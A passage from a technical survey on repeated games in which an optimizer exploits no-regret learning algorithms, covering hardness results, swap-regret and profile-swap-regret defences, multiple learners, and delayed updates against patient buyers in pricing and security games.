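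Suppose two linked points, $v$ and $u$, share an alarm. The optimizer first plays the setup action for $100N$ rounds, which lowers each point's action to a total of −100 and each alarm to a total of −150.

| After this stage | Total for v's action | Total for u's action | Total for the shared alarm | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | −100 | −100 | −150 | Neutral action |
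| 150 activations of v | 50 | −100 | 0 | v's action |
| 50 harvests of v | 0 | −100 | 0 | Any of the tied actions |
| 150 activations of u | 0 | 50 | 150 | Shared alarm |

The optimizer earns about 50 from $v$. It then activates $u$, but the alarm counts activations of both points, so the learner plays the alarm and harvesting $u$ earns nothing. If $u$ and $v$ were not linked, the optimizer could earn another 50 from $u$. Each point also has its own alarm, which stops the optimizer from harvesting more from one point by activating it for longer.

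A high total therefore requires a large independent set. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this holds even when the manipulator mixes actions. They can efficiently extract an independent set from the cumulative weight that any plan puts on each action, and the size of that set limits the plan's total. An efficient method for finding good plans could therefore be used to tell the two kinds of network apart efficiently.

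The constants in this proof imply that no efficient method can always earn more than about 28% of the best total in these games, a much larger loss than the travelling salesman construction implies. A fixed mixed strategy earns at most $1/(2N)$ per round, so in a large network almost all of the best total comes from changing strategy over time. The theorem covers learners that see the payoff of every action and compute their action probabilities from the history by a fixed rule. It does not cover EXP3, which sees only the payoffs of the actions it chose.

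### Why zero-sum games are easy

In a zero-sum game, where one player gains what the other loses, the optimizer can follow the rule from the previous section and play the best reply to the learner's current odds in each round. Its total then comes within $R$ of the best possible, and each reply is easy to compute.

For a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, Assos and colleagues found the best plan exactly. If the learner has $m$ actions and a learning rate of $\eta$, the optimizer's total is

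$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln m - \ln \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-\eta T\,u_O(\alpha,\, i)}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the average of the mixed strategies it played. The order of play doesn't appear in the formula, so the optimizer can do no better than play one mixed strategy throughout, and standard convex optimization finds it. For the penalty taker in the previous section, shooting left half the time gives exactly $T/2$. The extra goals from alternating sides come from the learner's updating in separate steps, which the continuous version smooths away.

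### Good plans without the best plan

An optimizer can gain from a learner without finding the best sequence. One option, the Stackelberg strategy, is easy to compute when the payoffs are known. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard method, which they credit to a 2006 paper by Conitzer and Sandholm. For each of the learner's actions, the optimizer considers the mixed strategies to which that action is a best response and picks the one that gives it the highest payoff. It then chooses the best of these strategies.

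In the two-by-two game, the optimizer can earn at most 1 when Left is the best response and at most 2.5 when Right is, so $V = 2.5$. Finding the best strategy for each of the learner's actions is a linear program, so the method stays fast in large games.

Beating the Stackelberg value can be easy too. The plan in the three-action game switches rows once and averages 0.9 per round, while $V$ is 0. A game with 20 rows and 1,000 rounds has about 380,000 plans that switch rows exactly once. A computer can simulate the learner's response to each plan and keep the best one. That plan may be far worse than the best possible sequence, but any plan that reliably beats $V$ is enough to exploit the learner.

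The hard games are also artificial, with payoffs tuned so that the alarms lead at exactly the right moments. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the difficulty survives small random changes to the payoffs. Assos and colleagues (2025) list several special cases for which efficient methods already exist, including certain auctions and contracts, and learners with a short memory.

### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

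All of these calculations use the learner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues showed that an optimizer that doesn't know them can't be sure of earning even $V$. Their proof uses two games, here called A and B, with a small adjustable payoff set to 0.1.

| Actions | Optimizer's payoff in both games | Learner's payoff in game A | Learner's payoff in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
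| Down, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game A the learner always prefers Right, so the optimizer's best choice is Down, which earns 0.1. In game B the optimizer can play Up half the time, which makes Left a best response and earns 0.5.

Suppose the learner plays Right from the start. To get 0.1 per round in game A, the optimizer must almost always play Down. But as long as it does, Right is also the learner's best response in game B. The optimizer sees the same behaviour in both games, and in game B it earns 0.1 instead of 0.5. If the optimizer plays Up more often than expected, the learner switches to an ordinary no-regret rule, which keeps its regret low against any opponent.

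This learner needs a rough estimate of how much the optimizer will experiment, because its switching point depends on this. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works against every no-regret learner, but it doesn't mean that payoffs are this hard to discover when the learner uses a common learning rule. Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which they are easier to discover.

In one setting, the learner has two actions and always shifts its odds towards whichever was better against the optimizer's last move. The optimizer tries a mixed strategy and learns from the shift which action is better against it. If the optimizer also has two actions, each test halves the range that can contain the mix at which the learner's actions tie, and ten tests locate that mix to within about a thousandth.

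In the other case, the optimizer knows the updating formula and the learning rate, so it can infer the learner's payoff differences from how the learner's odds change. In the four-round example, which uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1, a single play of Down moved the odds of Right against Left from 1:1 to 2:1. At that rate an action's weight doubles for each point it would have earned, so Right must earn the learner one point more than Left against Down. One play of Up reveals the difference against Up, and the optimizer needs only these two differences to predict best responses. If the updates are noisy, it has to repeat each test and average the results.

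Once the optimizer has learned enough, it settles on a strategy slightly to the safe side of the tie, such as playing Up with probability 0.49 in the two-by-two game. If the learner's regret grows with the square root of $T$, the shortfall from $V$ per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this rate is essentially the best possible. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Both methods also require the optimizer to see the learner's odds, but someone using an AI system usually sees only its answer.

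Learning by experiment can take far longer in games with many actions. Brown and colleagues constructed games in which, against one particular mean-based learner, the number of rounds needed to get close to $V$ grows exponentially with the number of the optimizer's actions. The learner has safe actions that do well against a varied history and give the optimizer a payoff of zero. The optimizer sees the learner's best response to a row only when that row makes up nearly all of the history, so each new test has to outweigh all the earlier ones. If every test doubles the length of the history, 20 tests take about a million rounds and 30 about a billion. Against a learner with low swap regret, the number of rounds in these games grows only as a power of the number of actions.

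Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, propose a more modest goal for the optimizer, which is to find a mixed strategy that no small change would improve much. For a fixed level of accuracy, and under some conditions on the game, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the game's size. But such a strategy can earn much less than $V$. In the two-by-two game, always playing Up earns 1, and playing it slightly less often earns slightly less, so an optimizer that tried only small changes could stop there and miss the strategy worth 2.5.

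### What predictions add

An optimizer might also start with a prediction of how the learner behaves, perhaps from a model trained on similar systems. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two forms of prediction, an estimate of the learner's payoff table and a simulator that predicts the learner's next move from any history of play.

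With a good simulator of the learner, the optimizer no longer needs an exponential number of interactions. It can start each test on the simulator from a blank history, whereas a real learner carries its history from one test to the next. Handina and colleagues prove that with such a simulator, the total number of interactions, including simulated ones, grows only polynomially with the game's size. The simulator must behave like a no-regret learner, and the strategy it recommends must be nearly as good as the true Stackelberg strategy.

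Deciding what to do with a prediction that may be wrong is harder, but in a two-by-two game the optimizer can easily test it. Suppose a prediction for the game with $V = 2.5$ puts the tie where Up has probability 0.48. The optimizer plays Up with probability 0.43 for a while, then with probability 0.53. If the learner settles on Right the first time and Left the second, the tie lies between those two probabilities, and the optimizer can return to 0.43 and earn about 2.43 per round. This works if the learner keeps its regret low over every long enough stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game.

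No way of checking a prediction works in every game. Handina and colleagues prove that in some larger games, no method can guarantee both of these against every no-regret learner: a payoff close to the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good, and low regret for the optimizer when the prediction is bad. Checking can also take as long as starting without a prediction. If a learner guarantees low regret only over stretches of at least 100 rounds, and each player has 10 actions, confirming a prediction can take on the order of 10,000 rounds.

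They do offer a weaker guarantee. If the optimizer knows how much regret the learner can build up over such a stretch, it can test the prediction and drop it if it fails. It then does about as well as in at least one of the outcomes that could arise if both players used no-regret rules, and sometimes better if the prediction is good. In a simulation of park rangers and elephant poachers, the rangers' algorithm gained from a correct payoff table and fell back on a safer rule when the table was wrong.

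### Several learners at once

Knowing every payoff isn't enough when the optimizer faces more than one learner. In D'Andrea's counterexamples, two learners play each other and the optimizer has only one action, so it can only collect its payoff. In this counterexample, each cell gives the payoffs of learner 1, learner 2 and the optimizer, in that order.

| | Learner 2 plays Left | Learner 2 plays Right |
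|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 plays Top | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Learner 1 plays Bottom | 0, 0, −1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The Stackelberg value is 1 because it is calculated at the equilibrium that is best for the optimizer, Bottom and Right. If the learners start at Top and Left, neither has a reason to switch, and the optimizer gets 0 forever. With a single learner, the optimizer's preferred response is at worst tied with another, and the optimizer can break the tie by slightly adjusting its mixed strategy. Here each learner would lose a full point by switching alone, so a small adjustment would not change their play even if the optimizer had other actions.

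The guarantee still fails if we assume the worst equilibrium. D'Andrea changes the optimizer's payoffs to 1 for (Top, Right), −1 for (Bottom, Left), and 0 for the other two pairs. Every Nash equilibrium between the learners now gives the optimizer 0. But no-regret learners can cycle through (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right) and (Bottom, Left), which give the optimizer 0, 0 and −1, an average of −1/3.

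Over time this cycle produces a correlated equilibrium, in which the pairs of actions occur with frequencies such that neither learner could gain by replacing every play of one action with another. For example, when learner 1 plays Bottom, learner 2 plays Left and Right equally often, so Top would have done no better. A Nash equilibrium also requires the learners to choose independently, which these two don't.

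D'Andrea repairs the theorem by building this possibility into the benchmark. If $\Phi$ stands for the frequencies of the learners' actions, the correlated Stackelberg value is

$$v_{\text{corr}} = \max_{\alpha}\; \min_{\Phi}\; u_O(\alpha, \Phi),$$

where $\Phi$ ranges over the correlated equilibria that the learners could reach when the optimizer plays $\alpha$. An optimizer that plays the maximizing $\alpha$ in every round earns at least this much per round, up to an arbitrarily small amount, in a long enough game. In the cycling example $v_{\text{corr}}$ is exactly −1/3, so no higher floor is possible there.

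The guarantee requires learners with low internal regret, which is closely related to low swap regret. For learners that have only low external regret, D'Andrea proves a similar floor in which $\Phi$ ranges over a larger set of frequencies, so the floor can be even lower.

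## Learning rules that cannot be manipulated

Low swap regret protects a learner from the kind of plan that works against mean-based learners. Deng and colleagues proved that the optimizer can't average more than the Stackelberg value $V$ in the long run against a learner with low swap regret, however many actions the learner has.

### Sorting the rounds by the learner's action

The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. For each action $b$ the learner played, let $\alpha^b$ be the mixed strategy that plays the optimizer's actions with the frequencies observed in that group. Both players' total payoffs for the group depend only on these frequencies, so each player gets the same total as if the optimizer had committed to $\alpha^b$ and the learner had responded with $b$ every time.

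If $b$ is a best response to $\alpha^b$, the optimizer averages at most $V$ in the group, by the definition of $V$. If $b$ isn't a best response, the learner would have earned more by playing a better action throughout the group, and the difference counts towards its swap regret. A learner with low swap regret can't make many such mistakes, so the optimizer can't average much more than $V$ overall.

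Hartline puts a number on "much more". If $r$ is the learner's swap regret per round, then

$$\text{optimizer's average payoff} \;\le\; V + C\,r,$$

where $C$ depends only on the game. It measures how much the optimizer can gain for each point that the learner loses by responding imperfectly.

In the three-action game, $V$ is 0, but the optimizer's plan earned 900 points in 1,000 rounds.

| Learner's action | Rounds | Optimizer's actions | Best response to them | Learner's loss from not switching | Optimizer's total |
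|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 550 | Top 500, Bottom 50 | Left or Right | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 450 | Bottom 450 | Mid | 450 | 900 |

The game's payoffs make the optimizer's 900 points exactly twice the learner's swap regret of 450. While the learner plays Right, each play of Bottom earns the optimizer 2 points and makes Mid 1 point better than Right, and each play of Top loses the optimizer 2 points and makes Mid 1 point worse than Right. The optimizer can't gain points while the learner plays Left or Mid, so $C$ is 2 in this game. Against a learner whose swap regret was 10, no plan could have earned the optimizer more than 20 points.

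In the simplest picture, such a learner keeps a separate set of totals for each action it plays. When it leaves Left after round 550 and tries Right, its totals for the Right rounds start at zero. One play of Bottom is enough to put Mid ahead in those totals, so the learner moves to Mid almost at once. The optimizer then loses 2 points per round for the rest of the game and finishes about 900 points down.

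### Every other rule fails in some game

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that a learner with high swap regret can't be safe in every game. If a learning rule has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, they can construct a game in which the optimizer earns at least $VT + R/2$ against it.

The four-round example that introduced swap regret shows how. The learner played Left twice and then Right twice, and its swap regret was 2 because Mid would have earned 1 in each of the Right rounds. This sequence becomes a game if the optimizer has one row that produces the payoffs of the first two rounds and another that produces those of the last two. The optimizer's payoff is set to half of what the learner would gain by replacing Right with Mid.

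| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | −½, 0 |
| Late | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | ½, 0 |

If the optimizer plays Early twice and then Late twice, the learner faces the original sequence and responds as it did before. The optimizer earns half a point in each of the last two rounds, for a total of 1, or $R/2$. No fixed mixed strategy earns anything, because the optimizer profits only if the learner plays Right when Mid would have been better for it, and a learner that best-responds to a fixed strategy never does this. The resulting game closely resembles the one that Deng and colleagues built by hand.

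The general proof follows the same steps with one row per round. Mansour and colleagues then reduce the number of rows to $2^N$, where the learner has $N$ actions, by letting the optimizer mix a standard set of rows to reproduce any payoffs it needs. Together with the theorem of Deng and colleagues, this shows that a learning rule has low swap regret if and only if no optimizer can manipulate it in any two-player game of this kind.

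The converse is a worst-case result. It assumes an optimizer that fully knows the learning rule and whose payoffs reward it precisely for the learner's mistakes. A learner with high swap regret may never face such an optimizer.

### The Blum–Mansour construction

Low swap regret doesn't require an entirely new kind of algorithm. In 2007 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a method for building such a learner out of ordinary no-regret learners, which Hartline sets out in his review. A learner with $k$ actions runs $k$ copies of a rule such as multiplicative weights and assigns one copy to each action. In every round it takes four steps:

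1. Each copy recommends a mixed strategy.
2. The learner looks for a mixed strategy of its own that satisfies a consistency condition. If it picks a copy with these probabilities and follows that copy's recommendation, it must end up playing each action with the same probabilities it started from.
3. It draws its action from this mixed strategy.
4. It reports the payoffs of all the actions to every copy, after multiplying them by the probability of that copy's action.

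Suppose there are two actions, and the Left copy recommends Left with probability 0.8 while the Right copy recommends Left with probability 0.6. The learner then plays Left with probability 0.75, because

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.75.$$

If the payoff in that round would have been 1 for Left and 0 for Right, the Left copy records payoffs of 0.75 for Left and 0 for Right, and the Right copy records 0.25 and 0. The consistency condition always has a solution, which is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain and can be found with standard linear algebra.

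Because of the scaling in the last step, each copy is evaluated only on the share of play that went to its own action. The Left copy's regret is therefore how much the learner would have gained by replacing Left with the best single substitute, and the multiplicative-weights guarantee keeps this small. The copies' regrets add up to the learner's swap regret because the consistency condition makes their combined payoff equal to what the learner actually earned.

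For payoffs between 0 and 1, a refined version of the construction keeps swap regret per round below $2\sqrt{(k \ln k)/T}$. In the three-action game, the learner's payoffs span two points instead of one and $C$ is 2, so the optimizer can average at most about 0.05 over 100,000 rounds, compared with about 0.80 for the two-part plan against plain multiplicative weights. The construction also works for a learner that sees only the payoff of the action it chose, using the same correction as EXP3, but this learner learns more slowly.

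### What the cap leaves to the optimizer

A learner with low swap regret is still easy to steer. In the two-by-two game, the optimizer can average close to 2.49 by playing Up 49% of the time, while the learner's average falls from 1 at the Nash equilibrium to about 0.51. The cap only prevents the optimizer from gaining more by changing its strategy over time.

The optimizer also has to find the right commitment, and the learner can make this difficult. Handina and colleagues describe a learner that keeps its swap regret low while pretending to have different payoffs. The learner punishes the optimizer for trying any strategy close to its Stackelberg strategy, until the optimizer abandons that strategy.

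How soon the cap takes effect depends on $C$, which can be arbitrarily large. In Hartline's example of slow convergence, where the learner loses only 0.01 per round by playing Left, $C$ is 100. Even swap regret of 0.004 per round allows the optimizer to average 0.4 in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0.

A large number of actions causes a more serious delay. The bound for external regret grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, but the bound for swap regret grows slightly faster than the square root of that number. The retailer's recommender described earlier fills seven slots from eighteen candidates, so it can show about 160 million different pages. If it treated each page as an action, multiplicative weights would need about 7,600 rounds to bring external regret below 0.1 per round. The Blum–Mansour bound guarantees the same level of swap regret only after about 1.2 trillion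 rounds, and the learner would have to store a weight for every pair of pages.

Language models choose among far more outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token replies, so a model couldn't store one weight per reply, let alone one per pair of replies. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that keeping full swap regret low is computationally intractable for a learner that chooses from a rich set of strategies. A developer who wanted this protection would have to group the outputs into a manageable number of options or accept a weaker guarantee.

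### When the learner has private information

The cap applies to games in which both players' payoffs depend only on their actions. In a Bayesian game, payoffs also depend on a context that the learner sees and the optimizer doesn't, such as the value of an item to a buyer. Mansour and colleagues proved that the natural extension of the defence, running a separate low-swap-regret rule for each context, doesn't work in these games.

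The auction with two bids, where the item was free at first and later cost 1, shows why. The seller earned more than any fixed price would have brought in, yet every buyer had zero swap regret. Buyers who valued the item at 1/4 or 1/2 paid exactly their value on average while they were buying, so they would have done no better by switching to the other bid.

The problem shows up when we sort the rounds by the whole plan, meaning what every kind of buyer was bidding at the time. Sorting by each buyer's own bid misses it because the groups then cover different periods for different buyers. In the first two thirds of the game, all buyers bid 1 and the average price was 1/4, which left no buyer worse off. In the last third, only buyers with values of 1/2 and 1 were still bidding, and the price was always 1. Buyers who valued the item at 1/2 lost 1/2 every time they bought it. They make up a quarter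 of the buyers, so switching them to a bid of 0 in this period would have saved $T/24$.

Mansour and colleagues built their stronger measure, polytope swap regret, on this idea. It treats each complete plan as a single action, and when the learner randomizes, the measure uses the breakdown into plans most favourable to the learner. They proved that low polytope swap regret limits the optimizer to the Stackelberg value in Bayesian games. But their algorithm's running time grows with the number of plans, which is $N^C$ for $N$ actions and $C$ contexts. Ten actions and ten contexts give ten billion plans. Sequential games such as poker have the same problem, because a plan must cover every position that could come up.

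They left open whether a learner really needs a guarantee this strong. In 2025 Eshwar Arunachaleswaran and five co-authors, including Mansour, found the exact condition, which they named profile swap regret. As Anagnostides and colleagues explain it, the measure looks only at the average record of play, meaning how often each combination of moves occurred. Suppose we can write this record as a mixture of one-shot outcomes with weights $\lambda_i$. In outcome $i$ the optimizer commits to a strategy $\alpha_i$ and the learner responds with $\beta_i$, which falls short of the best response by $\rho(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$. Then

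$$\text{Profile swap regret} = T \,\min \sum_i \lambda_i\, \rho(\alpha_i, \beta_i),$$

where the minimum covers every way of writing the record as such a mixture.

If profile swap regret is zero, the record is a mixture of outcomes in which the learner best-responds to a commitment. The optimizer earns at most $V$ in each of these outcomes, so it can't have averaged more than $V$. In the auction, the seller averaged 1/3 and $V$ is 1/4, so the buyers' profile swap regret must be positive. The 2025 paper also proved the converse, that a rule whose profile swap regret can grow in proportion to $T$ is manipulable in some game.

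Profile swap regret is also much easier to keep low than full swap regret. The 2025 paper gave an efficient algorithm, and Anagnostides and colleagues found a simpler one. Their learner tracks the gap between the actual record of play and a list of target outcomes in which the learner best-responds. Before each round, it solves a small zero-sum game based on this gap. The solution determines its next move and the next target, and ensures that the total gap grows no faster than the square root of $T$.

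The difficulty now depends on the number of dimensions needed to describe a strategy, which is 100 for ten actions and ten contexts. For a related measure, linear swap regret, the new algorithm's bound grows in proportion to this number, while the earlier efficient method's bound grew at least as fast as the number's fourth power. The learner must first rescale its strategy set into a well-rounded shape to get the better bound, and this rescaling may be slow for some sets.

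### Several protected learners

In D'Andrea's examples, two learners could leave the optimizer with less than its Stackelberg value. A second learner can also help the optimizer. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the optimizer gains by varying its play even though both learners use the Blum–Mansour construction.

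Every player chooses 0 or 1. Each learner earns a point for matching the optimizer, and the optimizer earns a point when the two learners choose different numbers. The learners see the same history and use the same settings, so both play 1 with the same probability $p$, but they draw their actions independently. They differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of one half when $p$ is one half.

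An optimizer that alternates between 0 and 1 keeps $p$ almost exactly at one half and earns about 0.5 per round. The best fixed strategy is to toss a fair coin, but chance runs of 0s or 1s then pull both learners the same way, and they differ less often. At the learning rate in the proof, the optimizer averages only about 0.485. The gap is small, but it doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. (It costs the learners practically nothing in this game, since each of them matches the optimizer about half the time either way.)

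If the learners could share random draws that the optimizer couldn't see, they could act as a single learner and use the single-learner defence. But Collina and colleagues have in mind competing sellers on an online marketplace, who may not trust each other and whom regulators often forbid to share information. They designed algorithms for such learners that keep each one's swap regret low and prevent joint manipulation. In every round, each learner computes a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game and plays its own part in it. In this game, the learners have their real payoffs, while the optimizer's payoffs come from the gap between past play and a set of target outcomes. The learners need to know one another's payoffs, but not the optimizer's.

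The scheme protects against joint manipulation only while all the learners follow it. A learner can check whether the others are following it by comparing its own payoffs with those expected under the scheme. If the gap is too large, it switches permanently to a version of the Blum–Mansour rule, which still keeps the learner's own swap regret low.

Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round is impractical in large games, and Collina and colleagues proved that learners cannot avoid this difficulty in general. They start from any two-player game and add an optimizer, each of whose actions has a payoff equal to what one of the learners would gain by switching to another action. The optimizer sees the probabilities with which the learners currently choose their actions, so it can gain whenever those probabilities are far from a Nash equilibrium. Learners that prevented this gain would in effect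 be finding equilibria. Fast no-regret algorithms that always prevented joint manipulation would therefore give a fast randomized method for computing approximate Nash equilibria, and no such method is known for games in general.

### Does the learner gain?

Preventing manipulation doesn't always raise the learner's payoff. Brown and colleagues studied games in which both players use low-swap-regret rules. They found that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which neither player randomizes), at least one player would earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. The penalty kick is one of the rare exceptions because it is zero-sum.

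A pure equilibrium doesn't guarantee stability either. In the two-by-two game, two low-swap-regret players settle on Up and Left, but the optimizer would earn more by committing. The learner would do better by always playing Left, because the optimizer's best response is then Up, which gives the learner 1 instead of about 0.5. However, a learner that always plays Left earns nothing against someone who always plays Down. Brown and colleagues also found games in which a rule with only low external regret does at least as well as one with low swap regret when the opponent has low swap regret.

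Some learners can even profit from being manipulable. Suppose the learner in the three-action game offers the optimizer a schedule that repeats every ten rounds:

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer's points | Learner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Bottom | Right | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | Bottom | Mid | −4 | 2 |

Under the schedule, the optimizer averages 0.2 per round and the learner 0.25. If the optimizer departs from it, the learner switches to the Blum–Mansour rule for the rest of the game, which limits the optimizer to about 0 per round, so the optimizer does best by keeping to the schedule. No single action would have earned the learner more than 0 against the same play, so its external regret stays low. Its swap regret is 0.3 per round, and the optimizer earns more than the Stackelberg value, so this learner is manipulable by definition.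 But a low-swap-regret learner would get at most 0.1 per round against the same optimizer. Brown and colleagues proved that schedules of this kind are possible in every game, and that the learner keeps its regret guarantee against opponents who don't cooperate.

The learner has to know what the optimizer wants before it can offer such a deal. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a learner that knows only a list of payoffs the optimizer might have, with a probability for each. It gives an efficient method for finding the no-regret rule that earns this learner the most on average. Without the no-regret requirement, the problem appears much harder, and the paper's method for that case is fast only when either the game or the list of possible payoffs is small.

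Their analysis describes each learning rule by its menu, the set of long-run outcomes that an optimizer can bring about against it. All low-swap-regret rules have the same menu, and the menu of every other no-regret rule contains those outcomes and possibly more. The ten-round schedule is an example of an extra outcome. Extra outcomes can help the learner if they lead an optimizer to choose one that is better for both, but an optimizer with different payoffs may choose one that is worse for the learner.

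A learner that knows nothing about its opponent might therefore look for a Pareto-optimal rule, meaning that no other rule does at least as well against every possible optimizer and better against some. In 2024 the same three authors showed that multiplicative weights is not Pareto-optimal in some games. Anagnostides and colleagues credit that work with showing that low-swap-regret rules are, in a certain sense, Pareto-optimal. A different rule may do better against a particular optimizer, but it does worse against some others.

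Much simpler rules can be enough in a specific setting. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) give the example of first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2024 that a seller in these auctions can't manipulate bidders who use gradient ascent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a strategy slightly in the direction that would have raised its payoff. The seller earns no more than it would by running the best single-round auction every time, even though these bidders don't generally have low swap regret. Collina and colleagues add that the bidders must adjust what they would bid at each rank in the distribution of possible values, and that two papers from 2026 extend the result to a wider family of rules.

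## Slow updates as a defence against patient users

A learner with low swap regret still adapts to whatever the optimizer commits to, so the optimizer can lead it to an outcome worth $V$. Other defences change when the learner acts on what it has learned. If feedback takes effect only after a long wait, an optimizer that misleads the learner loses something now and benefits much later, so it has little reason to try if it values the present more than the distant future.

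### How a delay discourages deception

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which the learner moves first. In each round the learner sets terms, such as a price, and the optimizer sees them and responds. The learner has to infer the optimizer's payoffs from these responses.

Suppose a security service divides its guards among several sites, and an attacker then chooses one to attack. An attacker who cared only about today would choose the site that offers the most now. One who planned ahead might attack a worse site for a while, so that the service moves guards there and leaves the better site exposed.

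The optimizer in this model knows the learner's rule and discounts future payoffs by a factor $\gamma$ per round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a payoff in the next round counts 99% as much as the same payoff now. This discount can reflect impatience or a 1% chance per round that the optimizer will leave the game.

A learner has a delay of $D$ rounds if its action in round $t$ depends only on what happened up to round $t-D$. Whatever the optimizer does in round $t$ therefore can't affect the learner before round $t+D$. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a deception can gain the optimizer at most 1 point in each round from then on. Seen from round $t$, those gains are worth at most

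$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \gamma^{D+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

An optimizer that maximizes its discounted total payoff will always choose a response whose immediate payoff is within $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ of the best it could get in the current round.

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 0.66 at a delay of 500 rounds and 0.004 at 1,000. At delays below about 460 rounds, it exceeds 1, the largest possible payoff, so it guarantees nothing. More patient optimizers require much longer delays. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a limit of 0.004 requires a delay of more than 12,000 rounds.

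### Learning from nearly honest answers

The optimizer can still mislead the learner when its loss from doing so is below the limit, so the learner has to tolerate small errors. Haghtalab and colleagues give a method for a seller to learn how much a returning buyer values an item, when that value is fixed and between 0 and 1.

The seller first asks for 0.5 and waits long enough to bring the limit down to 0.25. If the buyer accepts, the seller concludes only that the buyer's value is at least 0.25. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes only that the value is at most 0.75. A buyer with a value of 0.6 might refuse, since refusing costs only 0.1, but 0.6 is still within the seller's range. A buyer with a value of 0.8 would lose 0.3 by refusing, which is more than any later gain could repay.

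Each test removes a quarter of the remaining range, so narrowing it to about 0.01 takes 16 tests and, with $\gamma = 0.99$, about 13,000 rounds of waiting. Against a buyer that ignored the future, the seller could halve the range each time and finish in seven rounds. The seller keeps selling during the waits, at a price that starts at zero and rises as the range narrows, but stays low enough that the buyer has no reason to refuse.

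### Batches and unknown patience

Haghtalab and colleagues use Stackelberg regret to measure how much the learner loses by waiting. This is how much more the learner would have earned by using the best fixed terms against an opponent that always gave its best immediate response. The simplest way to create a delay of $D$ rounds is to run $D$ copies of a learning rule that take turns, each learning only from its own rounds. This can multiply the regret by $D$, because each copy makes the same early mistakes.

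Batching is usually more efficient. The learner plans a whole block of rounds in advance and updates only between blocks. With batching alone, a user's response in the last round of a block still affects the next round. Haghtalab and colleagues prevent this by running two copies of the learner on alternate blocks, so that the results of block 1 first affect block 3. This at most doubles the regret.

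The seller can do better still if the buyer's value varies from round to round. The seller can then rotate through a list of prices and drop a price once sufficiently old results show that it earns less than another. The only harm from the delay is that bad prices stay in the rotation longer. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret grows as $\sqrt{T} + T_\gamma$, where $T_\gamma = 1/(1-\gamma)$ measures the buyer's patience in rounds. The first term is the revenue a seller usually loses while learning prices, and the second is the extra loss due to the buyer's foresight.

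All this requires a delay matched to $\gamma$, which the learner may not know. For security games and pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues run several searches side by side with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each search keeps a range of possible answers. The optimizer may mislead searches with short delays, but those with long enough delays all keep the right answer in their ranges, so these ranges overlap. The learner drops ranges, starting with the shortest delay, until all the remaining ones overlap. The overlap then lies inside the range of the fastest search that the optimizer can't mislead. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) also uses delays when $\gamma$ is unknown, in a harder problem where the optimizer has private information that changes every round. The learner's regret there grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

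### Buyers who hold out for lower prices

The idea of slowing a learner down developed in research on online advertising. An ad exchange auctions space on a web page each time someone opens the page. Many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the revenue depends on the seller's minimum price. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) pointed out that a buyer can easily fool a seller who sets this price with an ordinary no-regret algorithm. If a buyer who values the space at 0.5 refuses every price above 0.05, the seller learns to charge 0.05. The seller has no regret, because the buyer would have refused any higher fixed price. An algorithm with a better regret guarantee would just lower the price sooner.

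Amin and colleagues therefore compared the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. One of their algorithms starts at a price of 1 and lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal. In a game of 10,000 rounds, they would set each cut at about 1%. A buyer with a value of 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$ then does best to refuse for about 140 rounds, until the price reaches 0.25, and the seller loses about half the possible revenue. In a game of 100 million rounds, each cut is only 0.01%, so the buyer gains little by holding out and accepts at about 0.495.

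They also proved that every pricing algorithm has regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$ against some buyer. The proof turns the repeated game into a single auction. This auction picks one round at random, with later rounds less likely in proportion to the discount, and applies that round's outcome. A buyer has no reason to misstate its value in this auction, and a seller who doesn't know the value can't collect all of it from every possible buyer.

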